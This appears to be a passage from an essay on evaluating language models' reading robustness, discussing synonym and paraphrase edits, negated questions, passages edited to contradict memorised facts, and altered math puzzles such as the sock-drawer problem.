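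The problem is more visible in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026). The study had a language model either replace words with synonyms or rearrange sentences, and tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and rearranged sentences lowered it by 1.64. In one example, however, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of his theory, so the edit removes information that a student would also need. On SQuAD, where the answer has to be in the passage and the editing model had to leave it unchanged, synonyms lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.4 points. This is probably a fairer estimate of how much wording matters in reading comprehension.

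Even a perfect score on paraphrases would not show that a model reads carefully. Suppose a passage states that a museum is open every Monday except in August, and the question is whether it is open on Mondays in July. A model that ignores the month will correctly answer "yes", both to this question and to any paraphrase, such as "Can people visit the museum on a Monday in July?" It would therefore pass the strict score used by Faghih and colleagues, which, much like contrast consistency, requires a correct answer to every version. Changing "July" to "August" would expose the error, because the model would still answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

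A model may do well on paraphrases because it understands the question or because it overlooks part of it. In HELM, GLM coped well with misspellings but less well with edits that reversed a review's verdict, which shows that results on the two kinds of test can differ.

### Negated questions

Yoon and colleagues made one of the few recent tests in which the answer has to change. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks (two each for factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about images). After checks on grammar and meaning, they had 105,048 examples. They measured how often a model's answer changed after the negation, counting only questions it had originally answered correctly.

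The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not clearly better than the open ones. Gemma 3-27B, an open model, changed its answer most often, in 62.6% of cases, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5. Both commercial models did worst on SynthWorlds, one of the two reasoning benchmarks, where they changed 34.9% and 31.6% of their answers.

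Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident about, even though knowing an answer well should make it easier to exclude. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal computations of four open models. They found that a negation weakens the model's support for the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type, such as Paris instead of Madrid. If the original answer has strong support, or is itself the model's favourite, this shift may not be enough to replace it.

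A high rate of repetition shows that a model fails to follow the question as written, but how much this matters in practice is less certain. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a person might read the "not" as a mistake. The negated questions also have many correct answers, so the test measures whether a model reacts to the edit, whereas a contrast set requires one particular new answer. Yoon and colleagues did not test any Gemini model or any of the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates could be quite different.

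### Edits that contradict what a model remembers

An editor can test whether a model reads the passage or relies on memory by changing the passage so that the remembered answer is wrong. The 2020 editors did this with the plant hormones in ROPES and the fighting at Cadiz in DROP. With a language model, asking the original question without the passage also helps, because it can show whether the model already knows the answer. If it does, a correct answer with the original passage is no evidence that it read the text, but if it gives the new answer when the passage changes, it must have used the text.

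A model that wrongly answers "1625" when the edited passage gives an earlier date may have overlooked that date, or may have noticed it and concluded that the passage was mistaken. The instructions should therefore require answers based on the passage, even where it conflicts with known facts. Otherwise a model would lose marks for correcting an error.

Mathematics problems allow a similar test, since a model may have memorised a problem's answer or its method. The mildest edit changes only the numbers. According to Kostić and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues generated new versions of school mathematics problems from templates and found that models were especially sensitive to changed numbers. A model that fails such a version may have memorised the old answer or got the new arithmetic wrong. Even a model that passes may be applying a memorised method without checking that it fits the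 problem.

A stronger edit makes the familiar method fail. In a well-known puzzle, a drawer contains ten black and ten white socks, and the question is how many someone must take out in the dark to be sure of a matching pair. The answer is three, one more than the number of colours. Adding ten red socks changes the answer to four, but the same rule still works. The rule fails if the pair must be black. In the original drawer, the first ten socks could all be white, so the answer is twelve. A model that answers "three" has recognised the puzzle but missed the requirement that the pair be black.
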